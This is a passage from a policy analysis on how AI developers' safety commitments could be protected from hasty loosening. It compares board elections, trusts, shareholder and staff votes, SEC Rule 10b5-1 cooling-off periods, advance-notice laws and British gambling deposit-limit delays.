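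A substitute would have to meet three conditions. It must be possible to replace the people who decide between the two votes, or the second vote only repeats the first. Whoever chooses them must know about the pending change when they choose, which 1.3 million early voters in Virginia did not. And the second group must be able to refuse at a tolerable cost to the company. A director who blocks a loosening shortly before a launch may cost the company a great deal of money, whereas a legislator who votes down an amendment leaves the constitution as it was.

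Two votes by the same board fail the first test. Directors may still learn something between the votes, as the Massachusetts legislators did, and a dissenter on a board of seven needs to persuade only a few colleagues.

### Annual elections and the Airgas case

Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A board could approve a loosening in spring, stand for election in June and vote again afterwards. This looks very similar to the Swedish procedure, except that the board usually nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats. A shareholder who wants different directors has to find them and pay for a campaign.

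The campaign would also be hopeless at many technology companies, because those with more than one class of shares usually leave their founders with most of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, gave its seven co-founders a single share carrying 50.1% of the general vote. The company warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

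The founders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors through their share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sit on the board. An annual election would let the founders judge a loosening that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, may have proposed. Ordinary shareholders would affect the result only if no majority of the founders agreed on how to vote, because the founders' share is then voted in the same proportions as the public's votes.

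The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. Anthropic's directors will then be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so each annual election will fill only about a third of the board's seats.

The Airgas litigation in Delaware shows how much protection this gives a board. In 2010 Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to buy its rival Airgas against the wishes of the Airgas board. The board relied on a poison pill, which makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large stake without the directors' consent. Airgas had nine directors in three groups, and in September Air Products won all three seats up for election. It needed another election to win a majority. To avoid waiting a year, it persuaded shareholders to pass a bylaw moving the next annual meeting to January 2011.

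The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the bylaw in November. It reasoned that the directors had terms of about three years, and that cutting those terms short amounted to removing them early, which required the votes of 67% of all shares, more than the bylaw had won. A staggered board can therefore lose one election badly and still control the second vote on a loosening.

To Air Products' surprise, the three new directors took advice and then joined the rest of the board in rejecting its final offer of $70 a share as too low. In February 2011 a lower Delaware court let the board keep the poison pill, and Air Products gave up. Air Liquide bought Airgas for $143 a share in 2016, so the new directors' judgement looks sound. A director elected to oppose a loosening might similarly see confidential test results and conclude that the safeguard was useless, or might come to rely on what management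 said. Shareholders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

### A loosening proposed in March

Timing is a further difficulty, even at a company without a controlling shareholder. Suppose a developer holds its annual meeting on 15 June each year and lets shareholders nominate directors between 120 and 90 days before it, which is a common window. The board first approves a loosening on 1 March 2027.

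| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Nominations open |
| 1 March | The board approves the loosening and publishes it |
| 17 March | Nominations close |
| 16 April | Earliest date the company can use to fix who may vote |
| 15 June | Shareholders elect directors |
| 16 June | The board votes again |

The two votes are 107 days apart, but an opponent has only 16 days to read the proposal, recruit candidates and nominate them. If the board waits until 18 March to hold the first vote, the interval is 90 days, but nobody can nominate a rival. If it waits until 14 June, the interval is two days, and many shareholders will have sent in their election votes weeks before. All three timetables put an election between the two votes, but only the first gives shareholders even a slight chance to elect rival candidates.

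A developer could prevent this by counting an election only if it had published the text before nominations opened. The board's March proposal would then have to wait for the June 2028 meeting, 473 days after the first vote. If the board had published on 14 February, it could have voted again after 122 days. Publishing two weeks later would add almost a year to the wait, so developers would learn to propose loosening their commitments in January or February. Such a delay may be acceptable for a promise meant to last, but some of Anthropic's recent revisions came less than a month apart.

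### Asking shareholders or members directly

American investment funds put some decisions to a shareholder vote without waiting for a director election. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund needs shareholder approval before it departs from a "fundamental" policy. The Act makes certain policies fundamental, such as those on borrowing and lending, and a fund can add others.

The Act accepts either more than half of all shares or 67% of the shares represented at a meeting where more than half of all shares are represented. In a fund with 100 million shares, a meeting representing 60 million could approve a change with 40.2 million votes. If the meeting represented 90 million, just over 50 million would be enough.

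A fund vote does well on the other two tests. Shareholders receive the proposal before they vote, and if they reject it, the fund keeps the policy they bought into. They are also different people from the directors, which partly makes up for the lack of an election. Votes are expensive, though, so funds tend to have few fundamental policies. A developer could copy that too, reserving shareholder votes for a few central safeguards and leaving technical detail to the board. This would answer the Sweden Democrats' complaint about protecting every sentence equally.

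But fund investors usually want to keep the policy, while shareholders in an AI developer may profit from dropping a safety commitment, so they may well favour a loosening more than the board does. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. Shareholders have no such duty when they vote. Some own shares in so many other companies that a disaster caused by AI would cost them more than an early launch would bring in, but relying on that would be unwise.

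The strength of this objection depends on what shareholders can do. If the board has to approve a loosening first and shareholders can only confirm or reject it, they cannot force through a change the board opposes. The vote might then add little protection, and directors could use it to avoid blame. An annual election is riskier because a dispute over one safeguard could lead shareholders to replace a cautious board with one that wants to remove several.

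Shareholders may also follow the board. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, which is now in the company's charter. Investors willing to give up their say on most matters seem unlikely to oppose the board over a safeguard.

Swedish cooperatives have the closest existing corporate equivalent of double passage. Most of them are economic associations, and Swedish law lets members of an economic association change its bylaws by voting for the change at two successive general meetings. A simple majority is enough at the first meeting, but two thirds of those voting must agree at the second. One meeting is enough only if every member entitled to vote agrees. If 100 members vote at each meeting, 51 can approve a change at the first and 34 can block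 it at the second, much as in the Dutch parliament.

The cooperative cannot call the second meeting until it has held the first, and the notice for the second must include what the first decided. Members therefore know what is pending, and they can refuse it without much disruption because the old bylaws stay in force. The weakness is that almost the same people can be entitled to vote both times, since the law does not require an election or a long gap between the meetings, and they can be a few weeks apart. Attendance can still change, because a member who ignored the first meeting may come to the second after reading the notice.

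Swedish housing cooperatives, which own many of the country's apartment buildings, follow a similar rule under their own statute and routinely use it when they update their bylaws. This shows that the procedure is workable for ordinary organisations. There appear to be no figures on how often the second meeting rejects what the first approved, so it is hard to say whether requiring a second vote changes many decisions.

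### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic's trust has five positions, one of which was vacant when the company issued its final prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. When Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined the trust, Anthropic said the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company.

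The trust's membership changes. Of the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October 2026, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had joined in June and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Anthropic announced that two founding trustees had left around the time Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined, and by October he was no longer listed. If the board had approved a loosening in May 2026 and the trust had voted on it at the end of October, half the trustees would have been new.

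However, the public has no part in choosing the trustees. The board already consults the trust about framework changes, so the trustees would know about a pending loosening when they chose a new trustee, and could pick someone who shared their view of it. Publishing the proposal before they filled a vacancy would let outsiders comment, although the trustees could ignore the comments.

The trust would lose the least by refusing a loosening, but it currently has no vote on one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's filing denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. If it can, it would presumably have to stop a loosening through the directors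 it can elect and remove. Dismissing a director over one footnote would be drastic, so a right to vote no would be much more usable.

Even the trust's influence over the board depends on its filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties, so if the remaining six directors had split evenly over a loosening, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. The post also reports that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Adding loosenings to that list would be a modest change and would give the trustees time to object, even without a veto.

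A veto would be worth little if using it put the trust itself at risk. Before the flotation, a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust, according to Fortune (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that a trust meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives could easily prove powerless in practice.

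That warning drew on what happened at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. It had the legal power to do so, but investors objected and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Refusing to loosen a safety commitment is a far smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, but it could provoke some of the same pressure if it delayed an important model.

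Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has been able to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of them also sat on the company's board, so if the board had voted first and the foundation second, almost the same people would have cast the second vote.

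The foundation's safety and security committee would be a better choice. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not on the company's board, and the committee could already hold back a release over safety concerns. But the arrangement may not last. It rests on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and an observer quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change them before going public.

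### A ballot of the staff

Employees understand a safeguard better than most shareholders do, and Anthropic already has a special class of shares that lets employees other than the co-founders vote on certain limited matters. It could add the loosening of safety commitments to those matters, although according to Mowshowitz, employees' votes can currently help the founders overrule the trust.

A fast-growing company would have many new voters within a few months, but management hires them. If the company told candidates about a pending loosening, some might choose not to join. Employees would find it harder to reject the loosening, because many own shares, work on the model waiting for release and depend on the managers who proposed the change. A secret ballot would protect individuals from retaliation but would not change what their shares were worth. In November 2023, when OpenAI's employees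 were expecting to sell shares at a high valuation, very few sided with the board against Altman, though they may have had other reasons for backing him too.

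## Does a cooling-off period stop insiders from choosing a convenient moment?

A cooling-off period can stop insiders from exploiting what they know, even without new voters, as long as it outlasts their private information. Since 2023, American executives who sell shares under advance plans have had to wait at least 90 days before selling to keep their legal protection, and earlier sales have almost stopped. But researchers disagree about whether executives now gain less from inside information. An AI developer also differs from an executive because it still has a model to release after waiting 90 days.

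### How executives used advance plans

American law forbids company insiders to trade shares on important information that the public does not have. Executives often learn such information, so they can find it hard to sell their own shares safely. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, adopted Rule 10b5-1 to help them. An executive who has no inside information can write a plan that fixes the amount, price and date of future sales, sets a formula for them, or leaves the decisions to someone else. If the executive later learns bad news and shares are then sold under the plan, the executive has a defence against a charge of insider trading, because the decision to sell came before the news.

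The original rule required no gap between adopting a plan and making the first sale. A finance chief who knew the quarter had gone badly could adopt a plan on Monday, sell on Tuesday and claim the defence when the share price fell. The defence did not cover this, but outsiders could rarely prove what the finance chief had known on Monday. Executives could also adopt several plans and later cancel the less profitable ones.

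Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that planned sales tended to follow good company performance and precede poor performance. An earlier draft, summarised by Mondaq, covered more than 100,000 trades by over 3,000 executives. Trades under plans beat the market by more than 6% over six months, compared with 1.9% for executives at the same companies who traded without plans. A sale beats the market when the shares do worse than the market afterwards. The rule was meant to separate trading from inside information, but it seemed to be protecting the best-informed trades.

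Larcker, Quinn and Tayan, in *Gaming the System* (2021), examined 20,595 plans that executives used to sell restricted shares between 2016 and 2020. When the first sale came within 30 days of the plan's adoption, the shares then did 2.5% worse than others in the same industry over six months. With a gap of 30 to 60 days they did 1.5% worse, and beyond 60 days the underperformance disappeared. It also disappeared when the first sale came after the company had announced its results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan.

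Plans for a single sale, which made up about half the sample, were an exception because their sales avoided losses however long the gap was. Perhaps some executives could foresee trouble more than a quarter ahead, in which case a wait of a few months would not stop them.

Other evidence was more favorable to the old rule. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023) found that planned sales were generally less opportunistic than unplanned ones, although planned sales were more opportunistic when a chief executive was selling a larger share of their wealth in the company. The restricted shares in the Larcker sample also account for only a small part of all insider sales. A minority of executives probably abused the plans, mostly by selling soon after adopting them.

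### The 2022 amendments

The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) added a cooling-off period that took effect on 27 February 2023. A director or senior officer now has the defence only if the first sale comes at least 90 days after adopting the plan, or two business days after the company files its financial results for the quarter of adoption, whichever is later. The required wait never exceeds 120 days. Others who use these plans, such as more junior employees, must wait 30 days. A company buying back its own shares does not have to wait.

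The SEC originally proposed a flat 120-day cooling-off period for directors and officers. A quarter lasts about 90 days and companies announce their results 30 days after it ends on average, so even if an executive adopted a plan on the first day of a quarter, that quarter's results would normally be public before trading began. Many law firms and companies objected that 120 days was too long. The final rule shortened the minimum but still tied the wait to the release of results.

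Suppose a company files its results for the first quarter of 2027 on Wednesday 5 May. The table shows when an officer could start selling, depending on when the officer adopted the plan.

| Plan adopted | 90 days later | Two business days after filing | 120-day limit | First sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 4 April | 7 May | 4 May | 4 May |
| 2 February | 3 May | 7 May | 2 June | 7 May |
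| 10 March | 8 June | 7 May | 8 July | 8 June |

If the officer learned on 9 March that the quarter was going badly, a plan adopted the next day would be of little use. The bad news would be out a month before the first sale, so the share price would already have fallen. The rule has a small gap under the January plan, where the 120-day limit lets the officer sell the day before the filing. This will not often matter, because most companies announce their results before they file them.

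The SEC also made it harder to get round the cooling-off period. When they adopt a plan, directors and officers must certify in writing that they have no inside information. The SEC restricted overlapping plans, and people can use the defence for only one single-sale plan in any 12 months. Companies must disclose in their quarterly reports which directors and officers have adopted or ended plans, and sellers must tick a box on the form that reports each sale made under a plan.

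Changing the amount, price or timing of a planned sale now counts as adopting a new plan. Suppose the officer with the March plan lowers the minimum price on 20 April. The 90-day wait starts again and runs until 19 July, and the officer must also wait for the second-quarter results. If the company files those on 4 August, the first sale moves from 8 June to 6 August. Without this provision, an executive could adopt a harmless plan in advance and rewrite it after learning inside news. Trivial edits do not restart the waiting period. The law firm Jenner & Block gives the example of adjusting a plan for a stock split, which changes the number of shares but not their total value.

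The SEC's restart rule is narrower than Indiana's rule for constitutional amendments, under which any change of wording restarts the process. A safety framework could copy the SEC's version by listing the features that restart the clock when they change, such as the capability threshold, the safeguard and the models covered. Correcting a typing error would then not restart it. A developer could still change the threshold's effect by editing a definition elsewhere in the document, so the list would have to cover changes in effect as well as in wording.

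### Did executives stop profiting?

Insiders waited longer to sell after the rule changed. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, studied 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Among planned sales with an available adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adopting the plan fell from 31.1% before the amendment to 1.7% after it. Some of the remaining quick sales came from plans that executives had adopted before the amendment took effect. Most of the early sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption, so many executives sold almost as soon as they could.

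Kim and colleagues also found that planned sales became less profitable. Abnormal returns, which measure how the shares did compared with the market, rose by 1.9 percentage points over the 30 days after a planned sale and by 6.3 points over 180 days. Executives had tended to sell before the shares fell, but now the shares held steady or rose slightly after a sale. Planned sales also became 3.4 percentage points less likely to precede disappointing earnings. Markets were falling for much of the earlier period and rising for most of the later one, which could distort the comparison, but the results for planned sales held up under several other ways of measuring returns.

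Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, studied 158,000 sales by executives and reached a different conclusion. They too found unusually high profits from quick sales and single-sale plans before the reform, and they agree that the reform closed these loopholes. But executives' abnormal returns did not fall. They suggest that some executives had already been restraining themselves, and that others moved their opportunistic sales to the limit of what the new rule permits. The cluster of sales just after day 90 would fit the second explanation.

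The two teams used similar data, and it is unclear why their results differ. The change in timing is therefore much better established than the change in profits.

Even if profits did fall, the wait may not be the only cause. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, point out that companies apply insider trading law through their own policies, which often require a lawyer's approval before an executive adopts a plan. Regulators and law firms had been urging companies to tighten these policies since 2020, so tighter policies may have caused part of the fall in profits. They explain less of the change in how soon executives sold, because the share of quick sales stayed near 30% until the rule took effect and then dropped at once.

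Executives could also avoid the wait by selling without a plan, but this did not happen on a large scale, since planned sales fell only from 52.5% to 50.3% of the total. The share fell by 8.6 percentage points more among executives who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan than among others, mainly because they made fewer planned sales while their unplanned sales stayed roughly level. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the opportunism disappeared rather than moving elsewhere, although these executives still seemed to profit from inside information when they sold without plans.

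Cancellation remains a weak point because an executive who expects good news can end a plan and keep the shares. Another cooling-off period starts only if the executive adopts a new plan. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after executives cancelled plans. Companies must disclose cancellations, but only in the next quarterly or annual report.

Critics had warned that a long wait would drive honest executives away from the trading plans. Pengfei Ye and two co-authors tested this by looking at companies that stopped using them (*Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Earlier sales at those companies predicted falls in the share price, which should not have happened if the companies had left only because of the extra trouble. More companies than before started using the plans, and the newcomers'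 sales showed no sign of opportunism. This is mildly encouraging for a delay rule in AI, where a similar worry is that developers would make fewer promises if they could not drop them quickly.

### How long a developer's information stays private

A developer that raises a capability threshold because of unpublished test results is using inside information in much the same way. Waiting removes an executive's profit, because buyers pay less for the shares once the bad quarter is public. But a developer still benefits from a higher threshold after the test results come out, because it still doesn't have to add the safeguard. The delay must therefore last long enough for the old threshold to cover the launch, or at least long enough for outsiders to see the results while the old threshold is still in force.

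The important number is the time between the first worrying result and the planned launch. The table shows how long the developer would have to delay the launch to use the new threshold if it published the change on the day of that result.

| Time from first result to planned launch | Postponement with a 90-day wait | Postponement with a 120-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
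| 75 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 150 days | None | None |

Anthropic changed the footnote in May 2025, eight days before a launch, so either wait would still have been running at launch. With a longer gap between the change and the launch, both waits could end in time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, at least 195 days later. If OpenAI had had a safety framework then and had loosened it on 31 August, a 120-day wait would have ended on 29 December, 75 days before the launch, and OpenAI could have used the new rule without postponing the release.

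A fixed wait is weakest against a developer that tests early and takes its time, although early testing is otherwise a good habit. Developers also learn about a model before training ends, from testing partly trained versions and from the performance of smaller models. They rarely publish the date of the first worrying result, so outsiders setting a fixed wait have to guess how long it should be.

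Tying the wait to published test results, as the SEC ties its own to financial results, could avoid the guesswork. The old threshold would stay in force until a minimum period had passed and the developer had published its test results for any pending launch that the change would affect. Developers often publish such results at launch, so they would have to publish early or launch under the old threshold. OpenAI showed in August 2026, with its warning about Astra, that early publication is possible. A summary would usually be enough, since detailed results on weapons or hacking could help attackers.

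This kind of rule also adjusts if information comes out less often. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal would adapt Rule 10b5-1 to match, and SRFC, another law firm, expects this could mean longer waits for directors. There is less reason to copy the 120-day limit, because an executive may have no control over when the company files its results, whereas a developer decides when to publish its own tests.

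### Ways round the wait, and limits of the comparison

Like executives who adopt overlapping plans and cancel the unprofitable ones, an AI developer could announce several loosenings months ahead, before it knows which ones it will need, and withdraw the rest when its test results arrive. Withdrawing a loosening does no harm, since the stricter rule stays in place, but a stock of pending changes would let the developer weaken almost any safeguard at short notice. An expiry date for pending changes, like the one the Dutch parliament adopted for constitutional amendments, would limit the stock.

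A developer can also reinterpret its commitment without changing the text, much as an executive can sell shares without a trading plan. For example, staff could decide that an ambiguous test result does not cross the threshold, which would not trigger a cooling-off period. Executives must at least report sales made outside a plan, whereas a developer's decision that a threshold has not been crossed may leave no public record.

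Share sales are also easier to study than changes to safety frameworks. Each sale has a date, a price and an amount, so researchers could compare well over 100,000 of them, yet they still disagree about whether the reform reduced profits. Safety frameworks change far less often, and a reworded threshold has no abnormal return to calculate, so it might take years to notice that a delay rule for them had failed.

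Prosecutors and the SEC also enforce securities law. In *United States v. Peizer*, prosecutors accused Terren Peizer, an executive, of adopting trading plans while aware of inside information, and a jury convicted him in 2024. The SEC brought a parallel civil case. As Honigsberg and Jackson describe, many law firms then advised companies to re-examine how they approve plans. Executives therefore have a strong reason to want the defence, and waiting is one of its conditions. Kim and colleagues found several hundred sales under newer plans that broke the 90-day rule, and those sellers lose the defence.

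A developer that ignored a voluntary wait would lose nothing comparable. But California already requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. A legislature could provide that a loosening has no legal effect until the wait ends, so a developer that launched under the new text too early would breach the old one.

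## When does advance notice protect the people who relied on a promise?

Advance notice protects people when they can act usefully on it before the change takes effect, and when whoever made the promise loses something by failing to warn them. Customers, employees and investors could act on notice that an AI safety framework will be weakened, although many would have little reason to. The wider public, which has the most to lose, could do very little.

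### Five duties to warn

| Promise | Notice | Who gets it | What they can do | If the notice is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future pension benefits (US) | 45 days for most large plans | Affected employees and their unions | Protest, bargain or leave | $100 a day per person; in the worst cases, the old benefits continue |
| Jobs, in a mass layoff or plant closing (US) | 60 days | Workers or their union, state and local officials | Look for work, retrain | Up to 60 days' back pay and benefits; up to $500 a day |
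| Credit card terms (US) | 45 days | Cardholders | Reject many changes, or stop using the card | Damages and action by regulators |
| A fund's investment policy (US) | 60 days | Shareholders | Sell their shares | Action by the SEC |
| A platform's terms for businesses (EU) | At least 15 days | Business users | End the contract | The change is void |

Section 204(h) of ERISA, the main American law on private pensions, requires employers to warn employees before significantly cutting the benefits they will earn from future work. The law originally required at least 15 days' notice, according to the IRS. Congress added a tax on late notices in 2001, as the Federal Register (2003) records, and regulations later lengthened the notice period for most large plans. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, puts the tax at $100 a day for each participant, up to $500,000. An employer with 1,000 participants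 could reach that maximum in five days. Deliberately withholding the notice can cost far more, because employees may then keep the old benefits if those are better.

A notice can also mislead. In 1997 the insurer CIGNA told its employees that a new pension plan was an improvement. The plan left many of them worse off and saved the company about $10 million a year. After a long lawsuit on behalf of some 25,000 people, the courts made CIGNA pay better benefits. The trial judge reasoned that honest notice would have let employees protest, find another employer or sue in time. An AI developer could similarly mislead readers by announcing its new safeguards without saying which ones it has dropped.

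### Layoffs and the employers who gave no warning

Advance notice of a layoff gives workers time to prepare, though they cannot stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* explains that workers can use the law's 60-day notice period to look for other jobs or arrange retraining, while states prepare to help them. This seems to do some good. *Dislocated Workers*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 47% of employers surveyed a few years after the law passed said notice had helped their workers.

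But many employers ignored the law. About half of those surveyed gave no notice, and many others gave less than the required time, according to GAO's summary of the 1993 report. Even so, GAO found that employers were more likely to give 60 days' notice than before the law.

GAO's *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* looked at 8,350 plant closures and mass layoffs from 2001. The Act appeared to cover only 24% of them, partly because it exempts many layoffs that affect less than a third of a workforce. Employers gave notice for about a third of the covered events, roughly 670 in all.

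More recent figures look better. Revelio Labs' *Warning Layoffs Ahead* reports that employers filed more than 60% of their 2024 notices at least 60 days before the layoffs, compared with 13% in the pandemic year of 2020. These percentages leave out employers that filed nothing, so they are weak evidence of how many employers obey the law.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the weak compliance. No government agency enforces the Act, so workers have to sue. According to the Transparency Policy Project, an employer that loses may owe up to 60 days' back pay and benefits, roughly what it would have paid during the notice period anyway. If only half of the employers that skip notice end up paying, skipping it costs about half as much on average as giving it, unless the work done in those 60 days is valuable.

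### Rules that let people leave

Cardholders have a stronger position than laid-off workers. Under the CARD Act of 2009, an issuer must give 45 days' notice before significantly changing a card's terms. Cardholders can reject many changes before they take effect, though BankersOnline, a site for bank staff, lists exceptions for increases in the minimum payment and for accounts more than 60 days overdue. The issuer can respond by closing the account, but the law limits how quickly it can make the customer repay the balance. When the issuer raises the interest rate, the old rate usually still applies to the existing balance, so a customer can avoid the new rate by no longer using the card.

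Fund investors can leave even more easily. If a fund's name suggests a particular kind of investment, such as European bonds, the SEC's names rule requires the fund to keep at least 80% of its assets in investments that match it. The fund must give shareholders 60 days' notice before it drops this 80% policy, unless it has made the policy fundamental, in which case they must approve the change. Investors in an ordinary mutual fund who dislike the change can sell their shares back to the fund on any business day.

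Some closed-end funds do not buy back shares on request and have no stock exchange listing, so their investors may be unable to sell. Under amendments that the SEC adopted in 2023, such a fund generally needs a shareholder vote to drop the policy. It can avoid the vote by giving 60 days' notice, offering to buy back shares at their full value and buying all the shares that investors offer. The SEC accepted notice in place of a vote only where investors could get out. This is good support for the idea that notice protects people only when they have a remedy, and it suggests that notice alone may not protect the public, which cannot sell its exposure to AI risks.

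The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and their business users requires less notice but has a stronger penalty. A marketplace must give its sellers at least 15 days' notice of new terms, or longer if they need more time to adapt, and sellers can end the contract. A change made without this notice is void, and a seller does not have to prove any loss. That would also be an advantage in AI, where it would be hard to put a price on 60 days without a safeguard.

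### Promises people have already relied on

American regulators consider notice insufficient for some promises. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a warning titled *AI (and other) Companies*. It told companies that rewriting their terms to use customers' data for AI training could be unfair or deceptive. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) quotes the FTC's objection to telling consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) explains that a business that collected data under one set of privacy promises cannot drop them without the customers' consent.

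The FTC settled its first case of this kind in 2004. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, had changed its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with other companies, without telling customers or asking their permission. It gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the data, an amount unlikely to deter a large AI developer. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* also criticized the 2024 warning as late, since Google had already updated its privacy policy in July 2023.

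Pension and credit card law make a similar distinction. An employer can reduce the benefits employees will earn next year, but generally not those they have already earned, and a card's old interest rate usually still applies to the old balance. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that the developer has already released. Customers adopted it, and critics may have accepted its release, partly because of the safeguards published at the time. That is a good reason to keep those safeguards on that model and apply weaker ones only to later models. But this would protect the public less than pension law protects employees, because the later models, which would have the weaker safeguards, will usually be more dangerous.

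### Rushing to act before a rule applies

Companies can use the time before a new rule takes effect to do what it will prohibit. President Obama signed the CARD Act on 22 May 2009. According to the Federal Reserve, it took effect in three stages, beginning with the 45-day notice requirement that August. The main limits on raising interest rates on existing credit card balances followed on 22 February 2010, 276 days after the signing.

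Card issuers had known since December 2008 that similar limits were coming, because the Federal Reserve had already adopted some. Between that month and July 2009, the lowest rates advertised by the largest banks rose from about 10% to about 12%, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts. In November 2009 the House of Representatives voted 331–92 to make the limits take effect sooner, but the Senate never passed the bill. Issuers were also losing money in a recession, so they would probably have raised some rates anyway.

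In 2005 Congress made it harder for people to clear their debts through bankruptcy, and gave them 180 days before most of the new rules applied. More than two million bankruptcy cases began in 2005, but only about 600,000 began in 2006. Many people probably used the notice period to file under the old rules.

If a legislature required AI developers to give notice before weakening their safeguards, but the law took effect nine months after it was signed, developers could weaken them without notice until then. Lead times are normally long so that businesses can change their systems and train staff. A developer needs no preparation to leave a safeguard as it is, so a notice requirement that applied only to weakening safeguards could start on the day the law is signed.

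### Gambling limits in Britain

British online gambling has the closest existing rule to a delay that applies only to loosening. Customers can limit how much they deposit in a day, week or month. Under the Gambling Commission's *RTS 12*, a gambling company must apply a lower limit immediately. It can raise a limit only if the customer asks, waits at least 24 hours and then confirms the request. If a customer with a £100 weekly limit asks for £500 at 9pm on Friday, the £100 limit stays until they confirm the increase, which they can't do before 9pm on Saturday.

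Most notice periods let a change take effect unless somebody stops it, but under the British rule the change lapses unless the player confirms it after the wait. A safety framework could work the same way if the board had to approve a loosening again once the wait was over. A board that no longer needed the change would then keep the old safeguard by doing nothing.

The regulator has had to deal with ways around the rule. According to the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025), some respondents pointed out that players could avoid the wait by setting a new limit over a different period. The Commission replied that such a switch counts as an increase if it lets the player deposit more, and that removing the limit also counts as one. Some gambling companies had also switched customers to "net" limits, which subtract withdrawals from deposits, and customers complained. A player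 with a £200 monthly limit who deposits £200 and withdraws £50 can deposit another £50 that month under a net limit, but nothing more under the usual definition. The current standard reserves the name "deposit limit" for the usual, stricter definition.

Some respondents wanted a longer wait, but the Commission thought 24 hours was enough time to reflect, and that a much longer wait might lead customers to remove their limits or never set any. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Applying behavioural insights to design better safer gambling tools* (2021) describes a trial that provides some evidence for this worry. When the trial added features such as recording a reason for the limit and receiving reminders of it, fewer customers set a limit, though those who did chose lower ones on average.

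Gambling customers can set deposit limits so high that they hardly restrict them. The Behavioural Insights Team (2022) reported that only about one in five British accounts had a deposit limit, and that more than a third of monthly limits were above £50,000. An AI developer that disliked a delay rule could similarly set thresholds so high that it would never need to loosen them.

### How many players wait and then raise their limit?

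There appear to be no published figures on how many British players confirm an increase in their deposit limit after the 24-hour wait. The nearest evidence is from Finland, where Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, followed 4,328 new customers of a gambling site for 90 days. The site applied lower limits immediately and higher ones after seven days. Of the 1,225 customers who set a limit, 399 (33%) raised or removed it.

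Those 399 customers also lost more money than those who left their limits alone, so the wait seems to have helped least the people who most needed it. The trial did not compare the seven-day wait with a shorter wait or no wait, so we cannot tell how many other increases it prevented.

Australian evidence is similar. Heirene, Vanichkina and Gainsbury (2021), in *Patterns and Correlates of Consumer Protection Tool Use*, examined the accounts of 39,853 customers and found that when people changed a limit, they most often raised it. They suggested longer delays and a chance to reverse the change during the wait. In a University of Sydney survey, nearly two thirds of people with deposit limits said they had not raised them in the past 12 months. A gambler interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* described the weakness of a delay: "You've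 just got to sit out three weeks".

Perhaps a third of people with limits raise them despite having to wait. A developer under lasting competitive pressure is probably more like that third than the rest.

### Rights that people rarely use

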